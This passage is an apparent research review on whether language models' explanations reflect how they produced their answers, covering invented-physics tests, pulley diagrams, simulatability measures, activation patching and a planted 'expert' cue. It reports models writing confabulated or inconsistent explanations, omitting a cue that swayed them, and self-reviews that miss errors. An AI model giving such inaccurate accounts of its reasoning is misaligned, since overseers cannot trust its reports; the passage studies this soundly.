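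Much of the improvement also had nothing to do with the grid. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the test walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models still did nearly as well. They had apparently learned from the demonstrations to rule out words that the example pairs had already used. Shuffling clearly hurt GPT-6.1-Terra and the two other closed models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, more. With demonstrations, these newer models also chose correctly among the last three candidates well over a third of the time. They must have used some information from the order of the walk, but nobody could inspect their activations to see whether they had formed a map.

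The grid stays the same throughout each problem, so these experiments concern a fixed structure rather than a changing state. Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations helped open models choose legal moves in Othello, where the position changes with every move, but they did not test whether the models used a representation of the board in those experiments.

Whether an encoded structure is used can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the model. If a probe could read a structure that the model didn't use in explaining the tanks, adding a few solved problems about other tanks to the prompt might lead the model to use it. The solved problems might just as easily teach the model a shortcut for writing good explanations, such as always mentioning the valve that failed to open.

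## What a consistent explanation shows

Suppose a model's explanations of the tanks always fit the description and the answer, and never contradict each other. If a person gave such explanations, we would conclude that the person understood the tanks. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a well-chosen question exposes all of them. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get both the definition and the poem wrong, so a correct definition is good evidence that the person can use the concept. The inference applies to a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

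A model that defines a concept correctly often fails to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But after a correct definition, the models still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met the researchers' constraints. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. These models are now old, and they could have learned the definitions from their training text. Testing them on a fictional system would have prevented that.

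### Explanations of invented worlds

At least four studies have scored explanations of made-up physics, but only one scored coherence. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) says that evaluations of reasoning about hypothetical worlds still focus on the final answer.

The study that scored coherence is by Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. It used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three worlds:

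- **F = mv:** a push sets a body's speed instead of its acceleration, so a block moves at full speed at once and stops the moment the push ends.
- **Aristotle's mechanics:** heavier things fall faster, and smoke rises because up is where it belongs. This one is historical, and the models had surely read that it is wrong.
- **Decay World:** every quantity one can measure, such as the swing of a spring or the spin of a top, shrinks by 1% per second.

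Zhang gave the models 10 to 12 everyday observations but did not tell them the laws. The models proposed rules, rewrote them more precisely, used them to predict new cases, and finally looked for errors in their own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session that contained only the text from earlier stages. Two judge models scored the content of the first three stages, and when they had many disagreements, a person settled them. For the first two worlds, the judges also scored the structure of the rules. A good set had few rules and no duplicates, and linked each rule to the observations and the rules to one another.

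| World | Content right at all three stages | Rules well structured | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 9 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 6 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 | not scored | – |

An explanation could be well organised but wrong, or the reverse. In Aristotle's world every set of rules was well organised, yet nine trials failed on content, five of them in the rules themselves. With F = mv, GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five trials but organised the rules badly in three. The structural test is rather weak because it doesn't check whether the rules contradict each other.

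The results from Decay World are more relevant to the tanks, and they show that a model can state a rule and still calculate with a different one. All 60 numerical predictions went in the right direction, but 23 were the wrong size. In the typical error, the model correctly stated that everything shrinks by a fixed fraction per second, then applied that fraction to an energy that hadn't been mentioned. For a spring whose swing should shrink from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, that mistake would give about 6 cm.

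In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the content, the model's review reported no error. A model's assurance that its explanation is consistent is therefore weak evidence that it is.

The other three studies scored explanations mainly for correctness. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) scores explanations from 0 to 3 on whether they apply an invented law or fall back on real physics. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) had 11 models run experiments in 22 simulated worlds, then submit an explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. The model with the smallest prediction error did not give the best explanations.

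Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, had 12 models explore simulated rooms where one law of physics differed from ours, without telling them to look for it. A judge model then checked whether each report stated the law correctly and whether the model's own experiments supported its claims. GPT-6-Astra's experiments supported 97.6% of its reports, but only 19.0% of the reports were correct. In one report, it correctly said that the red balls it had tested attract each other, but did not establish how the attraction depends on distance or whether other red balls attract too. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. A report can therefore fit everything the model observed and still miss the law, or state the law correctly without the evidence to support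 it.

These tasks are harder than the one about the tanks, because the description of the tanks states the rules. None of the four studies appears to have collected several explanations of one system and checked whether they agree, so the kind of consistency that impresses people most seems to lack a direct test.

### Pulleys described in code

The test in *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) was closer to the tanks in one respect, because the models had to work from a complete description of a mechanism. They saw only this description, which was written as code in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, and gave the position of every rope, pulley and weight. The systems were not fictional, since pulleys obey ordinary physics, but Robertson and Wolff drew the diagrams for the test and have not published them.

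In the first study, the models estimated each system's *mechanical advantage*, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift the weight, so a value of 2 halves the force. Values ranged from 1 to 5 across the 810 diagrams. The diagrams also differed in ways that don't affect mechanical advantage, such as the height of the ceiling, and some included extra pulleys that only redirect the rope.

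The models were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five values. Their estimates rose mainly with the number of pulleys, and they mostly ignored the ceiling and the thickness of the rope. After allowing for the number of pulleys and other features of the diagrams, Robertson and Wolff found that a higher true value went with higher estimates only in GPT-4o. Like counting valve openings, counting pulleys often gets close but ignores how the parts connect. It is a sensible shortcut because systems with more pulleys tend to have a greater mechanical advantage.

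The task in the second study was to identify which of two systems had the greater mechanical advantage. One worked, and the other had the same parts scattered at random. In the third study, the non-working system looked properly connected, but pulling the rope put no force on the weight. The F1 score in the table accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Models | Run in | Correct | F1 |
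|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the mechanical advantage | GPT-4, GPT-4 Vision, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o | February–March 2024; GPT-4o in May 2025 | 23–26% | – |
| Working system or jumble | the same four | March–April 2024; GPT-4o in May 2025 | 81% on average | 0.80 on average |
| Working system or connected dud | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o | May 2025 | 51% on average | 0.38 and 0.46 |

The drop to chance suggests that in the second study the models had noticed the disorder without working out how the parts connect. GPT-4o got 55% right in the third study, slightly better than chance, but this was probably luck. Robertson and Wolff checked for consistency by showing each pair in both orders. A model that could tell which system works should do about equally well on a pair in either order, so results for the two orders should be positively correlated. For both models, the correlation was −0.28,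 which is negative and not significantly different from zero.

The models in the second study also explained their answers, and the explanations tended to cite features that the diagrams didn't have. In one pair, GPT-4 correctly picked the working system, but said that it had more pulleys and a longer path for the rope. Both systems had three pulleys, and the length of the rope makes no difference. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models represented the systems well enough to choose between them, but that this representation was disconnected from their written reasoning. The third study allows a reading that credits the model with less understanding, in which it reacted to the jumble and then made up a reason. On either reading, the answers alone wouldn't have shown that the explanations were wrong.

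The studies tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and nobody seems to have repeated them on current models. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) tested models on pictures of pulleys and reports a wrong choice that came with entirely wrong physics, but those models are old too.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that even a perfect record on such tests would not settle the matter. The usual tests of faithfulness change the question or the written reasoning and check whether the model's outputs are still consistent. They don't examine the process that produced the answer, so they measure self-consistency. A model's answers and explanations could agree even if it produced them by separate processes,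 perhaps with no shared parameters.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight such tests, including those of Turpin, Lanham and their colleagues, on 11 models, and the results varied widely. On one task, the share of a small Llama 2 model's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model whose output barely changes when its input does, scored either 0% or 100% on each of the five tests of written reasoning. Because the tests disagree so much, passing one of them shows little, though some may still measure faithfulness, since each might catch a different fault. The models are from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are dated, but the argument still applies.

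They also propose a measure that gets a little closer to the process. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation by hiding random sets of words. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions, so a score of 1 means that every word has the same relative weight in both. If a model copied "2 litres" from the valve rule, that phrase should matter most for the answer, while the explanation would also depend on B's starting level and the order of the valves. The score should then be low. Parcalabescu and Frank are right to still call this a measure of self-consistency, because two different computations can use the same words.

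A model can consistently explain an answer that it did not produce. In the tanks example, we could give a second model the description, the question and the answer "2 litres", and ask why the first model gave that answer. The second model would have no access to the first one's activations, but it would work out the levels from the description and write the same explanation. If we then asked how much B holds at the end, or what would have happened if valve 1 had been opened first, its replies would agree with its explanation and with each other, because the description determines all of them. The first model might be explaining its own answer in the same way.

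Parcalabescu and Frank describe self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. That seems right for an answer and its own explanation, but it is less clear for explanations of different answers. A model might count valve openings on one question, follow the levels on the next, and report both methods accurately. Its explanations would then conflict even though each was faithful.

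### Predicting answers from explanations

The best reply to this argument comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. Their test has three steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
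2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features.
3. A different model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will say about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

If a₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ its accuracy with it, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

G = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

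The gain, G, is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanation delivers. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so G = 0.0955 / 0.2750, or about 35%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

The explanation might help just because it is sensible, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing it with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer, much like the second model explaining the tanks.

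| Explained model | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In most families, the advantage could come from the model rereading its written reasoning, but not in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning.

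However, between 88% and 95% of the gain survived the swap, so most of what made the explanations useful was available to an outsider. The rest of the gain need not come from access to what caused the answer. If a model judges the patient again while writing its explanation, it will probably give weight to the same features as it did the first time, and as it will with the next patient. Its explanation would then be a better guide to its answers than an outsider's, even if it had no access to its first judgement.

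Weak predictors also account for some of the gain. Without an explanation, the predictors too often expected the answer to change, and the explanation partly corrected this. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points of accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations help both people and model judges predict what a model will do. Reasoning written before the answer improved a weaker judge's accuracy by 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by 15, while explanations requested afterwards improved them by 32 and 16. Reasoning written first can influence the answer, so we would expect it to help more if explanations worked mainly by revealing causes. It didn't, which suggests that an explanation can be useful for prediction without describing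 how the model reached its answer.

Explanations can also mislead. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, contradicting that principle. The first explanation is coherent, so the inconsistency is visible only when it is compared with the second answer.

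The test would be harder to run on the tanks. A predictor that has the description can work out the right answers by itself, so if the model is always right, a₀ is already 1 and the explanation can't raise it. The test is useful only when the model makes mistakes. Suppose the model answers 4 litres and explains that valve 2 opened twice. A predictor that relies on this explanation would predict 4 again for a story in which B starts empty, where the right answer is 0. If the model did answer 4, the predictor would have learned something about the model from the explanation that it could not have learned from the description.

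### Asking what would change the answer

Researchers can ask the model, rather than an observer, to make the prediction. In a *self-generated counterfactual*, the model changes the question in a way that it predicts would have changed its answer. Researchers can check this prediction by giving the model the changed question in a fresh session.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. The researchers asked about every combination of features, so they knew the smallest change that would have worked.

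When asked just for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but the change was often far larger than necessary. To describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the biggest house in the data 46% of the time. Such an extreme example explains little about the original answer. When asked for the smallest change, the models often made one too small to work, and on the income data the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Random variation doesn't seem to be the cause, since 91% of one model's failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task.

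Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report more encouraging results for larger models. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse the models' own verdicts. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear link with general ability, but they compared models from different families, and their task penalized any edit that fell just short of changing the model's answer.

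Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that had the model name the evidence behind its verdict and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed the model's verdict less often. Anyone judging the explanations by how reasonable they looked would have preferred this prompt, although it made them less faithful by the study's measure.

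Despite these failures, models may still be able to answer the same question about the tanks, such as how much B must hold at the start for C to end with 4 litres. The answer, at least 4, follows from the description, so a model can work it out without knowing anything about itself. The income data, by contrast, don't show where a particular model draws the line between high and low earners. Success with the tanks would therefore not be evidence of self-knowledge, and a model's failure with the incomes is not evidence that it can't follow a described system.

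### What agreement rules out

How much a set of consistent explanations rules out depends on the questions. In one of the rooms that Yang and colleagues built, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped to the other colour. GPT-6-Astra then made two red balls collide, because swapping would leave both red and flipping would turn both blue. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping. More collisions between red and blue could not have ruled out either explanation.

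In the tank stories too, if valve 2 always works, a model that only counts valve openings can write explanations that never contradict each other. A few stories in which the valve sometimes fails are a better test than any number in which it always works. If the explanations stay consistent there and get the levels right, we can rule out guessing and the counting shortcut. The model must have worked out the levels somewhere between reading the description and finishing the explanation.

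But the model could have worked out the tank levels at any point. It would write a consistent explanation if it kept a running record of the tanks, if it put the levels together when the question came, or if it copied its answer and worked out the levels only to justify it. As long as the answer is right, the best justification is also the true account of the tanks, so all three methods produce the same text.

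They are more likely to differ when the answer is wrong, because an explanation cannot then agree with both the answer and the description. Better models give fewer wrong answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues similarly criticize earlier tests of faithfulness, which depend on models making errors and become less informative as errors become rarer. So the more reliably a model explains the tanks, the less we can learn from its explanations about how it produced them, unless we also intervene on its activations.

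## Whether the explanation uses what caused the answer

A model that explains why C holds 2 litres might reuse the activations that led to its answer, or it might write the same explanation without using them. Researchers have begun to compare a model's internal computations when it answers and when it explains, to tell these cases apart.

### Comparing what matters for each

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, which they first released in October 2024, made this comparison with activation patching. Their method has five steps:

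1. Run the model on a question and record its activations.
2. Replace a few words so that the right answer changes, and run the model again.
3. During this second run, paste in the original activations at one word and one layer, and measure how much this raises the probability of the original answer.
4. Repeat this for every layer and every word from the replaced ones onwards. The result is a map of where the answer's causes lie.
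5. Make a second map in the same way for the words of the model's original explanation.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, and unrelated maps would score about 0. Parcalabescu and Frank's measure works the same way but covers only the input words, while these maps also cover the layers.

Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without training to follow instructions, on three sets of 100 questions. Scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51. Models with instruction training scored higher in all nine comparisons, and more accurate models tended to score higher too. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the maps agreed better across words, with the layers combined, than across layers, with the words combined. This suggests that answers and explanations depend on the same words more than on the same stages of processing.

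The method itself produces some of the agreement. In the earliest layers, the two runs differ almost only at the replaced words, so a patch can have much effect only there, whether the model is answering or explaining.

The larger problem is that a map shows where an effect occurs but not what information produces it. If a model copied its answer from the rule for valve 2 and then properly applied that rule in its explanation, the maps for the answer and the explanation would agree at the words of the rule, even though the model used those words differently.

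In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism and look for the explanation's content in the model's activations instead. One question asks for the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. To answer "Sweden" by reasoning, a model must first identify the director as Ingmar Bergman. They checked whether the director named in the model's explanation could be read from its activations as it processed the question. Across four models and many such questions, the intermediate answer given in the explanation could be read in this way for 48% to 69% of the explanations that followed a correct answer. In a separate test on news and legal texts, they erased the concepts that an explanation named and measured the effect on the answer. After correct answers, an average of 53% to 96% of the named concepts had an effect, depending on the model and the texts.

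The erasure test comes close to the definition of a faithful explanation, since it checks that the explanation names something that affected the answer. But it does not show whether the explanation used the model's representation of that cause. Anyone who knows the film could name Bergman without access to the model's activations. An explanation could also use the representation without naming the cause.

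In the most favourable comparison, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (*Introspective Coupling*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to report whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change its answer. They then took pairs of questions that had the same hint but led to different answers and reports, and patched activations from one question into the other, once while the model answered and once while it gave its report. Patches that moved the answer more also moved the report more, with a correlation of 0.89 across words and layers. The correlation was 0.527 in a model that learned the same reports without a penalty for changing its answers during training.

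The difference between the two models suggests that training can tie a model's reports more closely to its answers. The correlation is harder to interpret because both tasks start from the same question. A model that worked out its answer again to write the report would probably also show a high correlation. These were also short trained reports about a hint, while an ordinary explanation can mention anything.

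### A known cause that explanations leave out

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, starts from a cause that the experimenter controls. Like the early studies of biased prompts, the experiment adds something to the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions begins with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X is always a wrong option. The model also answers each question without this cue, and the difference gives the cue's effect:

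effect on the answer = P(answers X with the cue) − P(answers X without it)

The main analysis covers three models, and Eftekharizadeh added Llama-3.2-1B afterwards.

| Model | Effect of the cue on the answer | Explanations that credit the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.4% |

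Much of Qwen3-8B's higher rate comes from questions where it resisted the cue. It mentioned the expert in 16.7% of those explanations, compared with 3.1% when it had followed the cue. The rates cover only the first 48 tokens of each explanation, so a model might have mentioned the expert later.

These rates don't show whether the explanations use the cue. An explanation that doesn't mention the cue may ignore it or may still be influenced by it. To look for such an influence, Eftekharizadeh put the answer X into the prompt, followed by "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The cue could then be changed from X to another wrong option, X′, without changing the answer, so any effect had to be in the explanation.

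One drawback of this design is that when the model did not follow the cue, it has to explain an answer it did not choose.

### Three kinds of evidence and their controls

Researchers usually offer one of three kinds of evidence that a model uses a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh argues that each kind can appear even when the model doesn't use the information, and pairs each with a control.

| Evidence | What looks like use | How it can arise without use | Control |
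|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A few components account for most of the cue's effect | Those components matter for writing any text | Components of the same kind, in the same layers and of similar general importance |
| Transport | Activations from the answer change the explanation when patched in | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue, or with a neutral sentence |
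| Recovery | A direction in the activations predicts which option the cue named | The information is decodable but inert | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, or a random direction with similar statistics |

Attribution can find a strong effect. In an earlier test with a more explicit cue, 24 of 476 components of Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random components. For the explanation, the top 24 components did 2.42 times as well as random ones on one set of questions, but only 1.85 times as well on another, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The effect was also too small compared with its variation between questions.

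**Transport.** The remaining tests measure how far an intervention moves the model's prediction of the explanation's first word. On this scale, 0 means no movement towards what the model would predict under the other cue, and 1 means as much movement as actually changing the cue produces. Patching activations from the answer into the explanation gave 0.194 when they came from a run with the original cue, which looks like a substantial effect. But activations from a run with the other cue gave 0.189. If Δ_X and Δ_X′ are these two effects, then

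generic part = (Δ_X + Δ_X′) / 2 = 0.1915

cue-specific part = (Δ_X′ − Δ_X) / 2 = −0.0025

Nearly all of the effect was therefore generic. Eftekharizadeh traced it to a misalignment that had placed activations from the cue's words on words of the question. In the corrected version, which compared the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length, the generic and cue-specific effects were both indistinguishable from zero. A further check, in which the expert recommended an option that did not exist, produced a generic effect of −0.053, about ten times the size of the corrected one, and again no detectable cue-specific effect. The transport test used only 40 questions and one model, and it could have missed a cue-specific effect up to about 2% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

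Eftekharizadeh compared activations at the last word before the model answers, across runs with different cues, and fitted a direction for each pair of options. On questions not used for fitting, these directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the differences between runs. Eftekharizadeh then edited the activations at that word while the model processed the request for an explanation. One edit erased the component along the direction, and another replaced it with its value under the other cue.

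If I_C is the intervention on the cue direction, I_0 is the same intervention on a control direction, and Δ is the effect on the explanation, then

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

Only this difference counts as evidence that the explanation depends on the cue. A small difference could still leave most of the effect unexplained by the cue, so Eftekharizadeh also set a stricter rule. A result passed only if the cue direction had a detectable effect of its own and the control very probably reproduced less than half of that effect. Eftekharizadeh fixed the rule before looking at the test questions and analysed those questions only once.

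### Scrambled labels

Erasing the cue direction had the largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, where it moved the prediction by 0.0028, or 0.28% as far as changing the cue itself did. The table compares this with the two kinds of control, each of which Eftekharizadeh generated three times. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Version | Effect of random direction | Specificity | Effect of scrambled direction | Specificity |
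|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0010 | 0.0038 | 0.0018 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | −0.0003 | 0.0032 | 0.0022 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | −0.0007 | 0.0035 | 0.0017 | 0.0011 |

With random directions as the control, the specificity is clearly above zero every time. A researcher who used only this control might have concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

The scrambled directions were fitted to the same activations by the same procedure, but with the option labels shuffled separately for each question. Erasing them reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the result failed this control. Erasing a scrambled direction typically removed about as much from the activations as erasing the cue direction did, so larger edits don't explain the failure. Subtracting the scrambled control left an effect of at most 0.0011, and in one of the three versions the remaining effect was not reliably different from zero.

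The effects were even smaller in the other two models in the main analysis. In Qwen3-1.7B, neither edit to the cue direction had a detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the component had a detectable effect of about 0.0001, but this effect did not pass the rule either.

### The result that passed

Llama-3.2-1B passed on one of the two edits. Replacing the component along the cue direction had an effect of 0.00047. Across all three versions of the controls, the scrambled directions reproduced at most 23% of that effect and the random directions at most 4%. Erasing the component had no detectable effect on the test questions, although it had seemed to have one on a smaller set that Eftekharizadeh examined beforehand.

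There are two other explanations for the pass. One is that the edit along the cue direction was larger, and a larger edit may have a larger effect. All the directions have the same length, but replacing the component along the cue direction changed the activations about three times as much as the same edit with a scrambled direction, and about twelve times as much as with a random one. This imbalance is hard to avoid because the fitting procedure searches for the direction in which changing the cue moves the activations. The cue direction would still have the largest effect after dividing each effect by the size of its edit, but nobody knows whether effects grow in proportion to size.

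The other explanation is that the model might be responding to whether the expert agrees with the answer, not to which option the expert named. Changing the cue changes both. If the model has to explain X, a cue that names X supports the answer, and a cue that names X′ contradicts it. This problem affects all the comparisons in the study.

The edit sizes also raise a doubt about the scrambled control. In Llama-3.2-1B, changing the cue moved the activations 36% to 39% as far along the scrambled directions as along the cue direction, compared with 8% to 9% for random directions. The scrambled directions therefore probably still contain some information about the cue, which would make sense because the procedure fits them to differences between runs that differ only in the cue. If the same is true of Llama-3.2-3B, some of the 61% to 76% may be a real effect of the cue. The control would then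 be too strict, and failing it would be weaker evidence against use than it seems.

### What the failed tests leave open

Eftekharizadeh concludes that these tests did not establish whether the explanations use the cue. This caution is justified because the recovery test edited only one direction at one word, in layer 2 or 3. Eftekharizadeh chose those layers because the cue was easiest to decode there, but the model may use it in other layers. The cue sentence also stayed in the prompt, and the edits did not change the activations at its words, so the model could still get the cue from them while explaining.

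The explanation seems to depend on the cue sentence, because changing the sentence changes the model's prediction of the explanation's first word. The scale from 0 to 1 is based on this change. It remains unclear whether the cue affects the explanation through what produced the answer or because the model reads the sentence again.

If there are two routes, patching one at a time may miss both. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why in a simple case. Let a and b be activations at two places, where the model normally computes b = ma + c, and let a₀ be the original value of a. Suppose the output contains the term

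(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

If one patches a, the model recomputes b and the second factor is zero. If one patches only b, a keeps its original value and the first factor is zero. The term is therefore zero unless one controls both values at once.

In real models, Kadu and colleagues found that patching one place at a time always picked up some trace of the interactions they considered. But in 171 of 185 runs, the measured mean square of this form of interaction was more than ten times as large when they patched both places. Single patches can also be reliable. In a well-studied mechanism in GPT-2, changing an earlier component altered a later one's effect by a median of only 2.6%. It is unknown whether the explanation has such a backup route to the cue, because the recovery test never edited the cue's words at the same time.

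### From a cue to the tanks

The name of the expert's option is in the prompt, so a probe can detect it in the first few layers. But the model has to compute B's level of 5 litres, so a direction that predicts this level would be better evidence of tracking than one that predicts the cue. Researchers would probably find that direction in later layers.

A cue such as "An expert chose X" does not explain why X is right, so a model that has learned to write good explanations may omit the cue even if it has access to it. By contrast, a good explanation of the tanks should include B's level. The low rates at which models credit the cue are therefore a poor guide to how often they would misreport their reasons for an answer about a described system.

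A described system also allows sharper predictions, because changing B's level determines which statements about the valves are true, whereas changing the cue has no obvious consequence for the explanation's first word. Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used such predictions to test reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of the stated steps had the predicted effect when patched at the most responsive layer, compared with 11.3% for patches at random positions. Editing the text of the same steps had the predicted effect in 88.2% of cases. Effects of this size are much easier to tell apart from a control than the 0.28% in Llama-3.2-3B, though they concern steps written before the answer, which can still influence it.

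The same controls apply to the tanks with small changes. For patching, the control can again be a reworded story in which B has the same level. If researchers use a direction for B's level, they should compare it with directions fitted to scrambled levels and report how much each edit changes the activations.

Here too, a patch can make the represented state contradict the answer in the prompt. For example, if the answer stays at 2 litres but a patch makes B start empty, C should end at 0. A patch that makes B start with 1 litre instead of 2 avoids this. Valve 2 still fails the first time and works the second, so C still ends with 2 litres, but the explanation should now give B's starting level as 1 litre.

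## Which internal states a model can put into words

If a patch changes the model's representation of B's starting level from 2 litres to 1, the explanation can reflect the change only if the model can put that level into words. The model might not be able to report a value, even if the value affects its later computation. It would then have to get the level for its explanation from somewhere else, such as the description.

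In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the internal states that a model can report. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that a model uses the same small set of representations to report its states and to reason silently. They call this set a *workspace* because many parts of the network read from it and write to it.

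### The Jacobian lens

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, lists the words that a model's activations dispose it to write, either next or later in the text. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer ℓ and a token t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change the final-layer vector at t and at every later token t′. The result is a table of slopes, called a Jacobian.
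3. Average these tables over many tokens and 1,000 texts to get a single table J_ℓ for each layer.
4. To read some activations h_ℓ, multiply them by J_ℓ and pass the result through the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, t and t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

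Averaging over many texts separates what the activations represent from how the model uses them in one text. In a question about legs, activations that represent a spider raise the chance of "8". On average over texts about different things, they should mostly raise the chance of "spider".

Each token has a direction at each layer, and Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. They call the combinations of a few such directions the *J-space*, which accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Its contents are meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the lens returns mostly noise, and in later ones it mainly shows the next word.

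### Swapping one concept for another

In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". This could be a coincidence of the kind that Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, compares to a scoreboard, which follows a game without influencing it. The researchers therefore exchanged the two concepts inside the model. If V holds the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", and c holds the amounts of each in the activations h, the edit is

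h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

If h contains 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", the edit swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of h unchanged. After the edit, the model answered "Rugby".

That result is partly to be expected, because the lens selects directions for their influence on what the model writes. The experiments on silent reasoning are a stronger test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated step produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

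In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the unspoken step ("spider") worked in layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answer ("8") did, so the model seems to use "spider" before it computes "8". This is evidence against the suspicion that the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the same concepts without the lens, by averaging activations, and split each one into its J-space part and the rest. The table shows how often swapping each part had the intended effect. For report, a swap succeeded if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers, and for reasoning, it succeeded if the answer matching the new step ranked first.

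| What the researchers swapped | Report | Silent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part | 59% | 61% |
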